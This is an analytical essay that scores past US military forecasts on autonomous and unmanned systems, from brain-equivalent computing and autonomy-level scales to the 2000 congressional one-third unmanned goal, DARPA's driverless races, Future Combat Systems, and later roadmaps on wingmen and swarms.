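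Supercomputers passed the human figure, measured in floating-point operations, in the year the roadmap came out. IBM's Blue Gene/L, at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, reached about 280 trillion operations a second in late 2005 while solving a large set of equations. The result is closer if instructions are counted instead. The machine's 131,072 processors ran at 700 million cycles a second, for a total of 92 trillion cycles a second. Each processor could start at most two instructions per cycle, so the ceiling was about 180 trillion instructions a second. The practical figure was lower, perhaps near the 100 trillion that the planners wanted.

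Supercomputers met the forecast years early, and by 2015 the choice of unit no longer affected the result. The fastest machine in the world that year, China's Tianhe-2, ran at about 34 quadrillion floating-point operations a second, about 340 times the human figure, and had more than 1,000 terabytes of memory.

The price forecast also came true early, although this result depends more on how operations are counted. In January 2025 Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for video games, at $1,999. It performs about 105 trillion floating-point operations a second at single precision (roughly seven significant digits). Each of its 21,760 arithmetic units can multiply and add in one step, which Nvidia counts as two operations. If that step counts as one, the total halves, and matching the human figure takes two cards, which cost about $4,000, still well under $10,000. On the strictest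 count, which treats an instruction driving 32 units as a single operation, the card falls short of the human figure by a factor of about 60.

The more generous count is fairer because the planners used MIPS as a rough measure of how much work a machine can do. Judged by the same card, microprocessors reached the forecast level late, since no single chip came near 100 trillion operations a second in 2015.

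Memory is harder to judge because the planners did not say whether they meant a processor's own memory or disk storage. The card holds 32 gigabytes, about a three-thousandth of the human figure of 100 terabytes. A handful of hard disks can store that much, but a processor reads them far more slowly than its own memory.

The 2005 edition advised the Pentagon to rely on the commercial market for processors, and the chip that met the price forecast was indeed a consumer product. The roadmaps also said that optical, biochemical or molecular processors might replace silicon, but silicon remained the standard material.

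### From computing power to a pilot's skill

The planners acknowledged that a machine would need more than a fast computer to match a pilot, writing that it would have to equal the brain in "speed, memory, and quality of algorithms". They gave dates for speed and memory. But they wrote that it was still an open question when software would amount to thinking, and that software was generally worse than people at recognising patterns. They therefore made no dated forecast of pilot-like skill that can be scored.

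The rest of the edition often reads as though hardware were the main obstacle. The planners blamed the processors of the day for the failure of the Pilot's Associate, a 1980s Air Force attempt to build a robotic assistant for fighter pilots. They expected to give a combat drone a fighter pilot's training by "a post-flight download in seconds". Air & Space Forces Magazine explained how robots could replace fighter pilots mainly by citing the planners' figures for processors.

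The download idea has some merit, because once one machine has a skill, it can be copied quickly and cheaply to a thousand others, which no flying school can do with people. But copying does not explain how the first machine gets the skill. In the planners' other account of learning, engineers would change the software after each crash so that the same circumstances could not cause another. That corrects known mistakes one at a time, but a pilot also has to cope with situations that nobody has met before.

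The planners also do not seem to have thought that a machine needed a brain's worth of computing power to win a dogfight. They expected drones to start taking over air combat in 2020-25, before the window for a human-equivalent computer small enough to fly.

Autonomous systems lacked more than computing power, although software that learns from examples needs a great deal of it. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), written seven years after supercomputers had passed the human-equivalent figure, found that military research had concentrated on navigation and done too little on perception, planning, learning and coordination between machines. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because no drone in 2012 carried anything like a supercomputer.

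Ten years later, Penney, Olsen and Deptula (2022) still thought that full autonomy might be beyond current technology, even for basic flying from take-off to landing. *Beyond Pixie Dust*, their briefing for the Mitchell Institute, an air-power think tank, used "full autonomy" to mean a system that directs itself and adapts, which in their view implies some machine learning. In *Beyond the buzzwords*, Joyce (2025) described fully autonomous combat aircraft as a destination for Australia's air force, and complained that people still used "automation" and "autonomy" as synonyms.

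### The case against levels

The Defense Science Board's task force reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of autonomy levels and recommended that the department stop using such levels. It objected partly because it found that most of the scales drew on popular versions of work that the engineer Thomas Sheridan had done for NASA. Sheridan wanted to describe how a person and a machine were sharing the work at a given moment, but others had turned his descriptions into a series of milestones for developers.

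According to the board, a ladder of autonomy levels misdescribes how these machines work. An aircraft performs many functions at once, and a person may control some while the computer handles the rest. A drone might hold its course by itself while an operator studies the video and a commander decides whether to fire. It would then be at several levels at once, and the mixture would change between take-off, search and landing.

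The board complained that levels draw attention to the computer and away from the people working with it. Designers who are told to reach level 6 add functions, and the armed forces then hire staff to cover whatever the functions can't do. The board reported that it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single round-the-clock drone patrol. As Predator collected more data, the number of analysts needed to sort it rose by 30 percent, yet only 5 percent of the data reached soldiers on foot. Automating take-off and landing could have cut Predator's operating cost by 30 percent.

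Those savings came from functions near the bottom of the autonomy scale. The board listed automatic take-off and landing, flying between set points, returning to base after losing contact, and path planning as proven techniques that the services underused. It also listed fault detection and health management, which are level 2 on the Air Force scale. In 2001 the Air Force planned to demonstrate level 8 by 2013.

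The board proposed replacing the levels with three questions for designers to ask about each system: who uses the autonomy, from the vehicle's operator up to the mission commander; how the division of work changes during the mission; and what side effects the autonomy has. One such side effect is that software that finds the best plan for an expected situation may cope badly with a surprise, and someone then has to notice and step in.

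Some of this criticism fits the Air Force scale poorly, because Sheridan's levels describe how much the person decides and most of the Air Force's describe what a group of aircraft can do together. But the objection to milestones fully applies, because the services had set dates for whole levels without saying what job the aircraft would do better as a result.

### The case for keeping them

Buyers and users still want a shorthand for how autonomous a system is. RoboticLab's *Autonomy levels* lists the usual reasons: owners can use a level to judge roughly what performance to expect, regulators can attach different rules to different levels, and planners sometimes need to forecast what a system will be able to do. Penney and colleagues add that pilots and engineers mean different things by autonomy, and argue that without a common language the Air Force risks delays, failed programmes and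 crews who don't trust their aircraft.

Their answer was to keep levels but stop giving one to the whole aircraft. They use five, from low automation to autonomous, and rate flying, navigation, mission tasks and teamwork separately. Their example is a "missile truck", a drone that carries extra missiles for a piloted fighter:

| Function | Suggested level |
|---|---|
| Flying the aircraft | 3, with 5 desired |
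| Navigation and formation | 3 to 5 |
| Choosing weapons and targets | 1 to 3 |
| Sharing data with the flight leader | At least 2 |

This deals with the board's point that a machine can be at several levels at once, but less well with the point that the mixture changes during a mission. The example also weakens the idea that the levels form a ladder, because Penney and colleagues thought a level 4 navigation system might be quicker to develop and train than a level 3 one.

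Others had tried to fix the measure before the board reported. Huang (2004) described a metric with three dimensions: task complexity, environmental difficulty and the amount of human interaction. Unlike the ten labels, it would distinguish a swarm over an empty test range from one over a defended city. In 2014 Air & Space Forces Magazine suggested evaluating autonomous systems much as the Air Force evaluates its own people.

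eVTOL News takes a position closer to the board's, that automation and autonomy differ only in how much someone supervises the task. On that view each task is either supervised or not, and "partial autonomy" just means a mixture of the two.

The board has the stronger argument about forecasting. A level can be a handy summary of an existing aircraft, but it is nearly useless as a prediction unless it comes with a task, the conditions and a pass mark. The three dated levels below have none of these.

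The tenth year ends in 2011 for the first four rows and in 2015 for the others. For speeds, one floating-point operation counts as one instruction.

| Statement | Forecast date | Event that counts | Tenth year | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force demonstrates level 6 (goal) | 2007 | No test defined | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |
| Navy demonstrates level 7 (goal) | 2008 | No test defined | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |
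| Air Force demonstrates level 8 (goal) | 2013 | No test defined | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |
| 1,000-gigahertz processors on sale | 2013 | None found | Cannot be scored | Not met |
| Supercomputers "could" match the human figures | 2015 | Tianhe-2, for speed and memory | Met | Met |
| Microprocessors match the brain's speed | 2015 | Graphics chip, by 2025 | Not met | Late |
| Processor of human speed costs about $10,000 | 2030 | Graphics card at $1,999, 2025 | Cannot be scored | Met |
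| PC's memory equals a person's | 2030 | Kind of memory not stated | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |
| PC-sized human-equivalent computer for aircraft | 2025-30 | Window still open | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |

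## The US law that set a one-third unmanned goal for 2010 and 2015

Congress put dates for unmanned forces into law in October 2000, before the first of the drone roadmaps came out. Section 220 of U.S. Congress' *Floyd D. Spence National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2001* (2000), the annual act that sets defence policy and permits spending, makes it "a goal of the Armed Forces" to field remotely controlled unmanned technology. A third of the "operational deep strike force aircraft fleet" was to be unmanned by 2010, and a third of the "operational ground combat vehicles" by 2015.

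Definitions at the end of the section narrow both halves of the goal. The deep-strike fleet meant the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft planned for fiscal 2010, plus at least 30 unmanned aircraft that could get through working air defences. Thirty drones would make up at least a third of the fleet only if it had no more than 60 crewed aircraft, so the Air Force might have needed more than 30. The ground half covered only vehicles the Army would buy through Future Combat Systems, its new programme to replace most of its armour, so tanks already in service did not count.

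The test for "unmanned" was looser. A vehicle could be autonomous, semi-autonomous or remotely controlled, as long as the forces could send it out, give it a new task, recover it and send it out again.

Later accounts dropped most of these conditions. In 2002 the National Academies wrote that Congress had "mandated" that at least one in three future Army systems be unmanned. *Senators Love Robots* (2006), a comment on the military news site Military.com, described a call for a third of all military air and ground vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. Some of the confusion goes back to John Warner, the Virginia Republican who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee and promoted the idea. Inside Defense reported that he told a budget hearing he wanted to replace a third of tactical aircraft and ground combat vehicles with unmanned ones within ten years, a much larger goal than the one Congress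 passed.

### The sponsor's reasons and the money

Warner gave his reasons in a *National Journal* interview, which appears in Government Executive's *Senate chairman pushes unmanned warfare* (2000). He thought the public would no longer accept casualties on the scale of past wars. He contrasted more than 50,000 American dead in Vietnam with no combat deaths in Kosovo the year before, and concluded that machines should take the high-risk missions. He also hoped high-tech equipment would attract recruits who wanted skills they could use in civilian life.

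He conceded that the deadlines were "a challenge". He meant them as clear targets for the services, which he expected to resist, as the Air Force had once resisted stealth because the idea came from DARPA. He said that every now and then somebody like him has to "take out their shotgun and fire it into the heavens" to get attention.

The Army was enthusiastic. Paul Hoeper, the civilian in charge of buying its weapons, said that developing unmanned ground vehicles by 2015 would not be a problem, and that the hard part would be learning to win battles with them. Philip Condit, who ran Boeing, also thought the technology could come fairly quickly, but he worried about paying for large-scale production at the same time as three new crewed fighters, which would mean spending at a "phenomenal rate". Kent Kresa was the head of Northrop Grumman, which, like Boeing, stood to sell the unmanned aircraft.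 He thought the main obstacle was a lack of will, writing in *For Unmanned Systems, the Time Has Come* that "institutional determination has not matched technological reach" (Kresa, 2000).

The funding was small relative to the goal. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2000) announced in May that it had added $246.3 million to speed up work on remotely controlled air and ground combat vehicles. The final act reserved $100 million of DARPA's budget for joint demonstration programmes with the military services.

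Apart from that, section 220 mostly required reporting. By 31 January 2001 the Secretary of Defense had to report schedules and funding, and estimate all costs through 2030. The Army had to explain how it would move from its existing plan for Future Combat Systems to one "capable of meeting the goal". The section set no interim targets and no penalty for missing the final ones.

### Three contests for driverless vehicles

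DARPA's best-known response was a series of races. In 2003 it decided to use a separate power to award cash prizes to speed up work on autonomous ground vehicles, and DARPA (2006) told Congress that this supported the 2015 goal. The races were stricter than the law in one respect, since they required "fully autonomous behavior and operation at all times" while Section 220 would have allowed remote control.

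| Contest | Course | Starters | Finishers | Within the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 142 miles of desert, 10 hours | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert, 10 hours | 23 | 5 | 4 |
| November 2007 | 55 to 60 miles of mock city, 6 hours | 11 | 6 | 4 |

Nobody won the $1 million prize in the first race, from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada. The best vehicle, from Carnegie Mellon University, covered 7.5 miles, according to DARPA (2014), and took a hairpin turn too fast. Another reversed after reaching sagebrush, and several never moved. The next day, DARPA announced a second race, and it later doubled the prize.

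Nineteen months later, Stanford University's car, Stanley, finished a new desert course in 6 hours and 53 minutes, averaging 19.1 miles an hour. All but one of the 23 starters beat the best distance of 2004. The slowest finisher was TerraMax, an Oshkosh truck. Officials stopped it at sunset for the safety of the crew following it, left it running in the desert overnight, and let it complete the route the next morning.

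The improvement came mainly from software. DARPA judged that every vehicle in the race was mechanically capable of finishing. Stanley was a diesel Volkswagen with five laser range finders, a camera and radar on its roof, and six computers in the boot. Its software combined the sensor readings into a map of safe ground and used the map to set the car's direction and speed. The teams used machine learning, in which software improves from examples, to tell passable ground from impassable.

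The 2005 report overstated one result. It said the finishers "demonstrate conclusively" that autonomous vehicles could cross rugged terrain at militarily useful speeds and distances. But DARPA had chosen and prepared the route, closed the surrounding area, and put a control vehicle with an emergency stop switch behind each competitor, and 18 of the 23 vehicles did not finish. The report acknowledged that driving safely in all environments, especially in towns and close to soldiers, remained a challenge.

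DARPA held its third driverless-car contest on a former air base in Victorville, California, and put 30 cars with professional drivers on the streets alongside the 11 finalists. The robots had to merge, park, take turns at junctions and obey California's driving rules, and the teams received their missions five minutes before the start. Boss, built by Carnegie Mellon with General Motors, won. It averaged about 14 miles an hour over 55 miles, according to The Engineer's *Boss wins the race*. NREC's *Urban Challenge*, from the university's own robotics centre, gives the course length as 60 miles. One team's vehicle pulled off the road into a carport. Cornell's and MIT's cars bumped each other at low speed, and both finished outside the six-hour limit.

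By the end of 2007, several groups had shown cars that drove themselves through light traffic on a closed site. None of these cars was a combat vehicle, and no army had fielded any of them.

### Future Combat Systems

The Army pursued the goal through a much bigger programme. General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, had proposed it in October 1999, after a decade in which heavy units had taken weeks to reach a crisis by sea. The programme would replace tanks of around 70 tons with vehicles of under 20 tons, light enough to fly in a C-130 transport aircraft. A network linking every vehicle, drone and sensor would provide better information to make up for the thinner armour.

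The Congressional Budget Office's *The Army's Future Combat Systems Program and Alternatives* (2006) describes 18 systems, including eight crewed vehicles and three ground robots. The Armed Robotic Vehicle would stand guard and provide cover. A second robot would carry cargo and find mines. The third, the Small Unmanned Ground Vehicle, would enter tunnels, caves and other confined spaces in place of soldiers.

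Each brigade would get more than 300 crewed vehicles and about 230 ground robots, so robots would make up roughly 43 percent of the total, well above one-third. Because the law counted only vehicles from this programme, equipping a single brigade would have met the goal, even while the Army still used about 28,000 older armoured vehicles.

The weak point was the schedule, which slipped by more than six years. In November 2002 the plan was to begin full development in spring 2003, have all 18 systems in production by 2006, and start fielding them in 2008. By 2006 the Army had moved the first fully equipped brigade to December 2014, one year before the law's deadline.

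As early as 2002, the National Academies doubted that the robots could keep up with the programme's pace. In 2004 the Pentagon's testing office reported in *Future Combat Systems Unmanned Ground Vehicles (UGVs)* that there would be no prototypes to test until fiscal 2008 or 2009. In Army experiments, existing robots crossed country at a quarter of the speed of crewed vehicles, and the testing office cited the failed 2004 race as further evidence.

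Auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress, had similar concerns about the whole design. Francis (2009), in *Defense Acquisitions*, testified that only 40 percent of the critical technologies were nearing maturity when development began in 2003, although Pentagon policy required all of them to be mature. The Army had thought it could finish the rest in three years. The crewed vehicles grew from 19 tons to 29, and the Army gave up on carrying them in the C-130. The software estimate grew from 33 million lines of code to more than 114 million.

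By 2009 the Army had spent about 60 percent of its development money and had reached only a preliminary design. That March, GAO reported that the programme was unlikely to stay within its latest cost estimate of $159 billion, up from about $80 billion in 2003. In June Francis judged the programme "not executable within reasonable bounds" of technology, time or money.

Defense Secretary Robert Gates had already decided to end the programme. According to the Congressional Research Service (2009), he said that the design of its crewed vehicles did not reflect the lessons of close combat in Iraq and Afghanistan, and that the programme had no place for the mine-resistant trucks that had worked well there. The robots were not his main complaint, but his decision ended the programme that funded them. The Pentagon replaced it with several smaller efforts. *Defense Acquisitions*, Sullivan's 2011 testimony,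 lists a new crewed combat vehicle, a tactical network, and a plan to pass some of the leftover technologies to infantry brigades.

Estimates of the cost of the Army's Future Combat Systems programme differ mostly in what they include. *The Army's FCS Hangover* (2010) counts $22.6 billion of development money, including $3 billion that had only been requested for 2010. The remaining $19.6 billion is close to the $19.9 billion, including termination fees, in *Army's Canceled Future Combat System Wasn't A Total Waste Of Money*, from the Lexington Institute, a Washington think tank. Though sympathetic, the Lexington account says the programme "never fielded a single usable weapon".

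### Scoring the goal, with and without bomb-disposal robots

The military clearly missed the aircraft half of the goal. The only candidate for an unmanned aircraft that could penetrate strong defences was J-UCAS, a combat drone programme that the Pentagon cancelled in 2006. When the Air Force retired its F-117s in 2008, the crewed fleet shrank and fewer drones were needed to reach one-third, but none were available. The services owned many drones by 2010, but these did not count toward the goal because they could not survive against working air defences.

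Whether the goal for ground vehicles was met depends on the definition used. In April 2015 Heidi Shyu, the Army's acquisition chief, said the Army would fall well short. According to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet 'Specific' Roles, Official Says*, she called the target "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and technically difficult, though robots had been useful for certain jobs, such as neutralising roadside bombs.

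Those bomb-disposal robots are hard to classify under the law. Soldiers steer them remotely, recover them and reuse them, so they fit its description of an unmanned system. The Army bought thousands of them for Iraq and Afghanistan. It is less clear whether a tracked machine small enough to lift into a truck is a "combat vehicle". It does a dangerous job in a war, but it usually carries no weapon and does the work of a person in a protective suit rather than that of a tank.

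Under the statute, the Small Unmanned Ground Vehicle would have counted toward the goal because it came through Future Combat Systems, but a similar bomb-disposal robot bought under an ordinary contract would not. On a literal reading, if the Army had bought a dozen Small Unmanned Ground Vehicles through the programme and no crewed vehicles, its "operational ground combat vehicles" would have been 100 percent unmanned, which Congress clearly did not intend.

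The planned brigade also depended to some extent on small robots. It had 300 crewed vehicles and 230 robots, and 150 robots would have made up a third of the combined total. If more than about 80 of the robots were small, the plan met the law's target only by counting some of them.

The goal is much harder to meet under the everyday reading, which is a third of all the Army's combat vehicles. With 28,000 armoured vehicles, the Army would have needed to add 14,000 robots or replace more than 9,000 of the vehicles with unmanned ones. It had far fewer large armed robots than either figure. Counting bomb-disposal robots would have closed part of the gap, but no official count for 2015 compares them with the armoured fleet on the same terms. Shyu's phrase "well short" suggests that the Army missed the goal even with these robots included, unless she had left them out.

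The result has not changed since 2015. Under the 2006 schedule, the last of 15 planned brigades would have received its equipment in 2026, and the Army would now have about 3,450 ground robots from the programme. Instead, it has tested prototypes of a Robotic Combat Vehicle, meant to scout and shoot ahead of crewed tanks, but has not made such machines a regular part of its brigades.

Ukraine's army has gone further in using ground robots. It sends them to haul supplies, lay mines and bring back the wounded, mostly with a soldier steering over a radio link. These machines would qualify as unmanned under the law's loose definition. Much of their work is carrying things, which supports Hoeper's remark that the hard part would be finding out what the robots were good for. But they don't count toward the law's goal, which covers only American forces.

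### Was a missed goal a failed forecast?

*Senators Love Robots* says of the goal, "Nobody expected it to happen, literally." If that is right, the law was only meant as encouragement, and Warner's remarks about markers and shotguns support this view.

Hoeper said publicly that meeting the 2015 goal would not be a problem. The Army then adopted a funded schedule that would have put the robots in the field seven years before the deadline. The schedule assumed that immature technologies would be ready in about three years. That forecast was badly wrong, and the Army was more responsible for it than Congress was.

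The case for the goal rests largely on the races. They were cheap. DARPA spent about $7.8 million on the 2005 contest, plus the prize. They attracted people who had never worked for the Pentagon, and 195 teams applied in 2005. Oshkosh moved technology from TerraMax into an Army supply truck and demonstrated it in January 2006. Another entrant, Team DAD, built a rotating unit with 64 lasers that could scan all around a moving vehicle, and sensors of this type later became common on self-driving cars. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, later started Google's self-driving car project, and veterans of the Carnegie Mellon team joined him. The project became Waymo, which now runs commercial robotaxis.

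It is uncertain how much of this to credit to section 220. DARPA's ten-year review said that the effects of the contests are hard to quantify. DARPA's power to award prizes came from a different statute, and it had every reason to mention Congress's own goal when writing to Congress. It might well have held the races anyway. A later page, DARPA's *Grand Challenge*, credits the contests with making fleets of autonomous cars "and other ground vehicles" a near certainty by 2025. That has held up fairly well for cars, but not for the military vehicles that the contests were meant to advance.

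The opposing argument is that a fixed share distorted planning. Section 220 required the Army to revise its agreement with DARPA on Future Combat Systems to include more unmanned technology, when the robots were among the program's least ready parts. It set a fraction and a year but did not specify what the machines were supposed to do. The Senate committee still favored this approach in 2006, when its bill would have required officials, before developing a new crewed system, to certify that an unmanned one could not do the work.

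In *Forecasting the Future of Warfare* (2018), Robert Scales, a retired general who led the Army studies from which the programme grew, blames the damage on timing. He thinks the concept was right but that the Army "locked too soon", committing to designs before the technologies could support them. In his view, most of those technologies matured about 12 years later. He has an obvious interest in that interpretation, but it fits the auditors' findings.

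There is little evidence that the law itself caused the programme's problems. Shinseki announced his idea a year before the act passed, and most of the trouble came from the network, the software and the weight of crewed vehicles. The quota for robots probably made an overloaded programme slightly worse. The law did more harm as a forecast, because anyone who took its dates as a sign of what Washington expected would have prepared for an army that was never built.

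In the table, the tenth year ends in 2010 for the law and in 2012 for the Army's schedule.

| Statement | Forecast date | Event that counts | Tenth year | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third of deep-strike aircraft unmanned (goal) | 2010 | None found | Not met | Not met |
| A third of ground combat vehicles unmanned, as the law defines them (goal) | 2015 | Programme cancelled, 2009 | Cannot be scored | Not met |
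| The same share of all Army combat vehicles, without bomb-disposal robots | 2015 | None found | Cannot be scored | Not met |
| The same share, with bomb-disposal robots | 2015 | No matching count | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |
| Army starts fielding all 18 Future Combat Systems (plan) | 2008 | Programme cancelled, 2009 | Not met | Not met |

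## US joint and Air Force plans for autonomy, 2007 to 2013

Congress had set a target share of unmanned vehicles and a year for reaching it, without saying what the vehicles should do. After 2007, the Pentagon's plans described at length what machines should decide for themselves, but their dates became looser with each edition.

In December 2007 the Department of Defense released its *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007-2032*, which added ground and sea vehicles to a series that had mostly covered aircraft. The planners had plenty of wartime experience to draw on. By October 2006 American and allied drones, not counting hand-launched ones, had flown almost 400,000 hours in Iraq and Afghanistan, and ground robots had responded to more than 11,000 roadside bomb incidents. Dyke Weatherington, who had also worked on the earlier editions, told reporters that autonomy would increase and that artificial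 intelligence might "one day" produce "thinking" drones to suppress air defences, as Gilmore reported in *Report Reflects Future for Military's Unmanned Systems* (2007). Two years earlier the planners had expected drones to take on that mission in 2005-10.

The Department of Defense next published the *FY2009–2034 Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap*, followed by editions in 2011 and 2013, while each armed service wrote its own plan.

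### The services' own plans

The Air Force published its Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan in the summer of 2009. It runs to 2047, the service's hundredth year. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Roadmap for Robotics* (2009), the Air Force expected the following:

- By 2020 it would field a replacement for the Reaper, the larger successor to the Predator, with more autonomy and the ability to jam enemy electronics.
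- Within ten years medium-sized drones would suppress air defences, evacuate the wounded, rescue stranded personnel, and give or receive fuel in the air.
- Drones would "soon" be able to intercept ballistic missiles and help fight enemy aircraft.
- At some point before 2047 drones would fly as wingmen to piloted aircraft, and one pilot might control several of them to swarm an enemy.

The Air Force missed the first two dates. It still flies the Reaper, and no US drone is publicly known to have taken over the suppression of air defences. The other two statements are dated too loosely to count as missed yet.

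A year later the Air Force's chief scientist finished *Technology Horizons*, a study of the research the service should fund between 2010 and 2030. Its "single greatest theme" was the need for more autonomy in nearly everything the Air Force does. *Technology Horizons* said that autonomy could bring "potentially enormous increases" in capability and save staff and money if the service implemented it correctly. This forecast is hard to prove wrong because any shortfall could be attributed to poor implementation.

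According to DefenceTalk's summary, the Army's 2010 roadmap had three phases. From 2010 to 2015, reconnaissance drones would spread to fighting units. From 2016 to 2025, the Army would "fully" integrate drones with greater autonomy, while airships and optionally piloted aircraft, which can fly with or without a crew, would emerge. From 2026 to 2035, it would use drones for cargo and medical evacuation, as well as nano drones small enough to fit in a hand.

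The predicted order was wrong in places. British soldiers were using nano drones in Afghanistan by 2013, 13 years before the Army's third phase was due to begin, probably because the phone industry had been making cameras and chips smaller for phones. The Marines used the K-MAX, an optionally piloted helicopter, to carry cargo in Afghanistan from December 2011. The Army cancelled its big surveillance airship in 2013, and no Army Black Hawk helicopter flew with nobody aboard until February 2022.

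The Army had called the roadmap "strictly a conceptual document" and warned against using it to set requirements. Weatherington had similarly told reporters that the Pentagon's 2005 edition did not direct "anybody to do anything", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Shephard Media's *US seeing implications of UAS roadmap* reports a warning that without immediate investment the Army would "never reach the end of the road map".

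### Why the planners wanted autonomy

Planners most often justified autonomy by the number of staff that drones needed. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* (2011) reported that the Air Force aimed for 65 round-the-clock drone patrols, which would take 1,750 pilots, or about 27 for each patrol. General Norton Schwartz, who led the Air Force, said that the trend could not continue indefinitely. General James Cartwright, the second most senior US officer, complained that analysts had to stare at "Death TV" for hours to find a single target.

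The 2011 planners no longer used the ten-step scale of the earlier editions. They used four levels, which describe how a person and a machine share the work:

| Level | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 1. Human operated | Follows a person's decisions, with no control of its own |
| 2. Human delegated | Runs functions such as engine control when a person switches them on |
| 3. Human supervised | Starts actions itself within a task that a person has set |
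| 4. Fully autonomous | Turns a person's goals into tasks and carries them out |

These levels avoid one fault of the old scale, because a single aircraft can reach the top level without belonging to a group. But like the old scale, they set no threshold for reaching each level, so a forecast based on them would have been just as hard to check.

The planners also wanted machines that could work where radio links fail, such as in caves, under water or where an enemy is jamming. They gave this reason less space than staffing, but it has turned out to be more important.

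### One operator, several aircraft

If staffing was the problem, the obvious remedy was to let one person fly several drones. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2013-2038* (2014) placed this in its middle period, 2017 to 2022. According to the roadmap, the Air Force's software for managing several aircraft "could be matured" to handle a number of drones in transit. This was a modest aim, because transit is the dull part of a mission, when a drone cruises between its base and the area it will watch.

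The Air Force did not make it routine for one operator to supervise several vehicles. The next edition of the roadmap, which covers 2017 to 2042 and which Route Fifty's *DOD's roadmap to integrated unmanned systems* (2018) reported as new in September 2018, listed this as a near-term goal. Five years earlier, the planners had expected it to be maturing by then. Sigala (2019), in *United States Air Force Applications of Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS)*, a master's thesis by an Air Force captain, found that pilots on the ground still flew most military drones, with little autonomy on board, and complained that the roadmaps gave no practical applications for autonomy.

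Experiments had gone much further. In a 2021 DARPA trial, one person directed about 130 small drones and ground vehicles in a mock town. Directing many cheap machines on a training ground carries little risk, but a Reaper costs many millions of dollars and may carry missiles over people's homes, so the person watching it is there partly to be accountable for what it does.

A related forecast was more accurate because it required no new autonomy. Planners in 2011 expected the Army to begin fielding a new model of its Apache attack helicopter in 2012, which would let the crew watch a drone's video, point its camera and change its route from the front seat. The first unit was ready in November 2013, about a year late. A person still steered the drone, but from a cockpit instead of a ground station.

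### Wingmen and air combat

A "loyal wingman" is an uncrewed aircraft that flies with a piloted fighter and takes orders from its pilot. In 2011 the Department of Defense wrote that near-term investment in automatic refuelling, data links for fast-turning aircraft, and autonomy would "enable" such operations. It placed an "unmanned wingman" on a chart whose columns run from 2011 to "2025+". In 2013 the department moved loyal wingmen to the long term, defined as "beyond 2020". That period overlaps the middle one, 2017 to 2022, by two years, which left it unclear when the wingmen were due.

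Air combat by unmanned aircraft had a discouraging precedent. In December 2002 a Predator over Iraq fired an air-to-air missile at a MiG-25 fighter, and the MiG shot the Predator down. The Predator was slow, and its operator saw the fight through a camera and a satellite link.

The wars of the time gave the Air Force little reason to try again. Its chief of intelligence, David Deptula, often cited the killing in 2006 of Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, who led al-Qaeda in Iraq. Two F-16s needed six minutes to deliver the bombs, but Predators had spent 6,000 hours finding him. Commanders wanted drones that could watch for a long time, which remotely piloted aircraft do well. Funding for developing and buying unmanned aircraft then fell by 33.4 percent in one year's budget. The Pentagon released the 2013 edition of its roadmap shortly before Christmas that year, and *DOD Looks 25 Years Ahead in Unmanned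 Vehicle Roadmap* (Garamone, 2013) listed the edition's two themes as "strategy and budget realities".

The Air Force returned to the idea with its collaborative combat aircraft. In April 2024 it chose General Atomics and Anduril to build prototypes. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A two months later. Anduril said that nobody flew its aircraft with a stick, even on the first flight. An operator gives the order and the aircraft flies the planned route itself, which corresponds to level 3 of the 2011 scale. The Air Force has spoken of buying at least 1,000 such aircraft. It planned a first batch of 100 to 150 and wanted them in service by the end of the decade.

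That would be at least a few years after the 2005 forecast's window for air combat closed at the end of 2025. In September 2023 software flew a modified F-16, the X-62A, in mock dogfights against a piloted F-16, with safety pilots aboard. In late November 2025 Turkey's Kizilelma, a jet-powered drone, shot down a target aircraft with an air-to-air missile, and in December Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat did the same in Australia, working with two crewed aircraft. If a demonstration is enough, drones met the 2005 forecast a few weeks before the window closed, although neither of the two was American. But the forecast's wording calls for introduction into operations, and drones have not met that standard.

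### Swarms

A swarm is a group of unmanned vehicles that coordinate among themselves instead of being steered one by one. Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian bomber bases used 117 small drones, but it was not a swarm in this sense because each drone had its own pilot.

The Navy had the earliest firm date. Before mid-2005 it was planning common radio links and controls for all its unmanned vehicles. Flight International reported that these would merge into one integrated system for land, sea and air vehicles by 2012, and that autonomous swarms mixing all three would follow "after 2015". The integrated system did not arrive on time. The 2018 edition of the Department of Defense's roadmap still criticized the Pentagon for buying many separate control systems that did not work together, and reported that its laboratories were trying to retrofit interchangeable parts. The swarm forecast depended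 on the integrated system, but it cannot be proved wrong because it has no end date.

The 2011 planners were more cautious. They defined swarms as large numbers of tiny drones "operating semi-autonomously" and said the services' wish to use them alongside crewed forces was one of the biggest potential challenges. In 2013 they described "smart teams" of unmanned systems that would operate in defended areas "beyond 2020".

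The first convincing American demonstration of a drone swarm came in October 2016, when three Navy fighters released 103 Perdix drones over California. The drones, each light enough to hold in one hand, flew in formation and made decisions together without a leader. No service put Perdix into routine use.

Ukraine has since used a more practical kind of swarm in combat. By September 2025 its units had used software from a local company, Swarmer, in more than 100 attacks. A typical group had three drones, one to scout and two to drop bombs. A person chose the target area and approved the attack, and the drones worked out the route and the order of their strikes. These groups are far smaller than the swarms in the Pentagon's illustrations, but they meet the definition of a swarm because the drones divide the work among themselves.

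In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a programme to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline, August 2025, the forces had received hundreds. One of the first types chosen was a larger relative of the Switchblade. The 2013 planners had described the Switchblade as an expendable drone that a soldier could launch by hand or from a tube, with an optional explosive charge. They had identified the right kind of weapon ten years earlier, but mass production was missing. Ukraine's factories, by comparison, made well over a million small drones in 2024.

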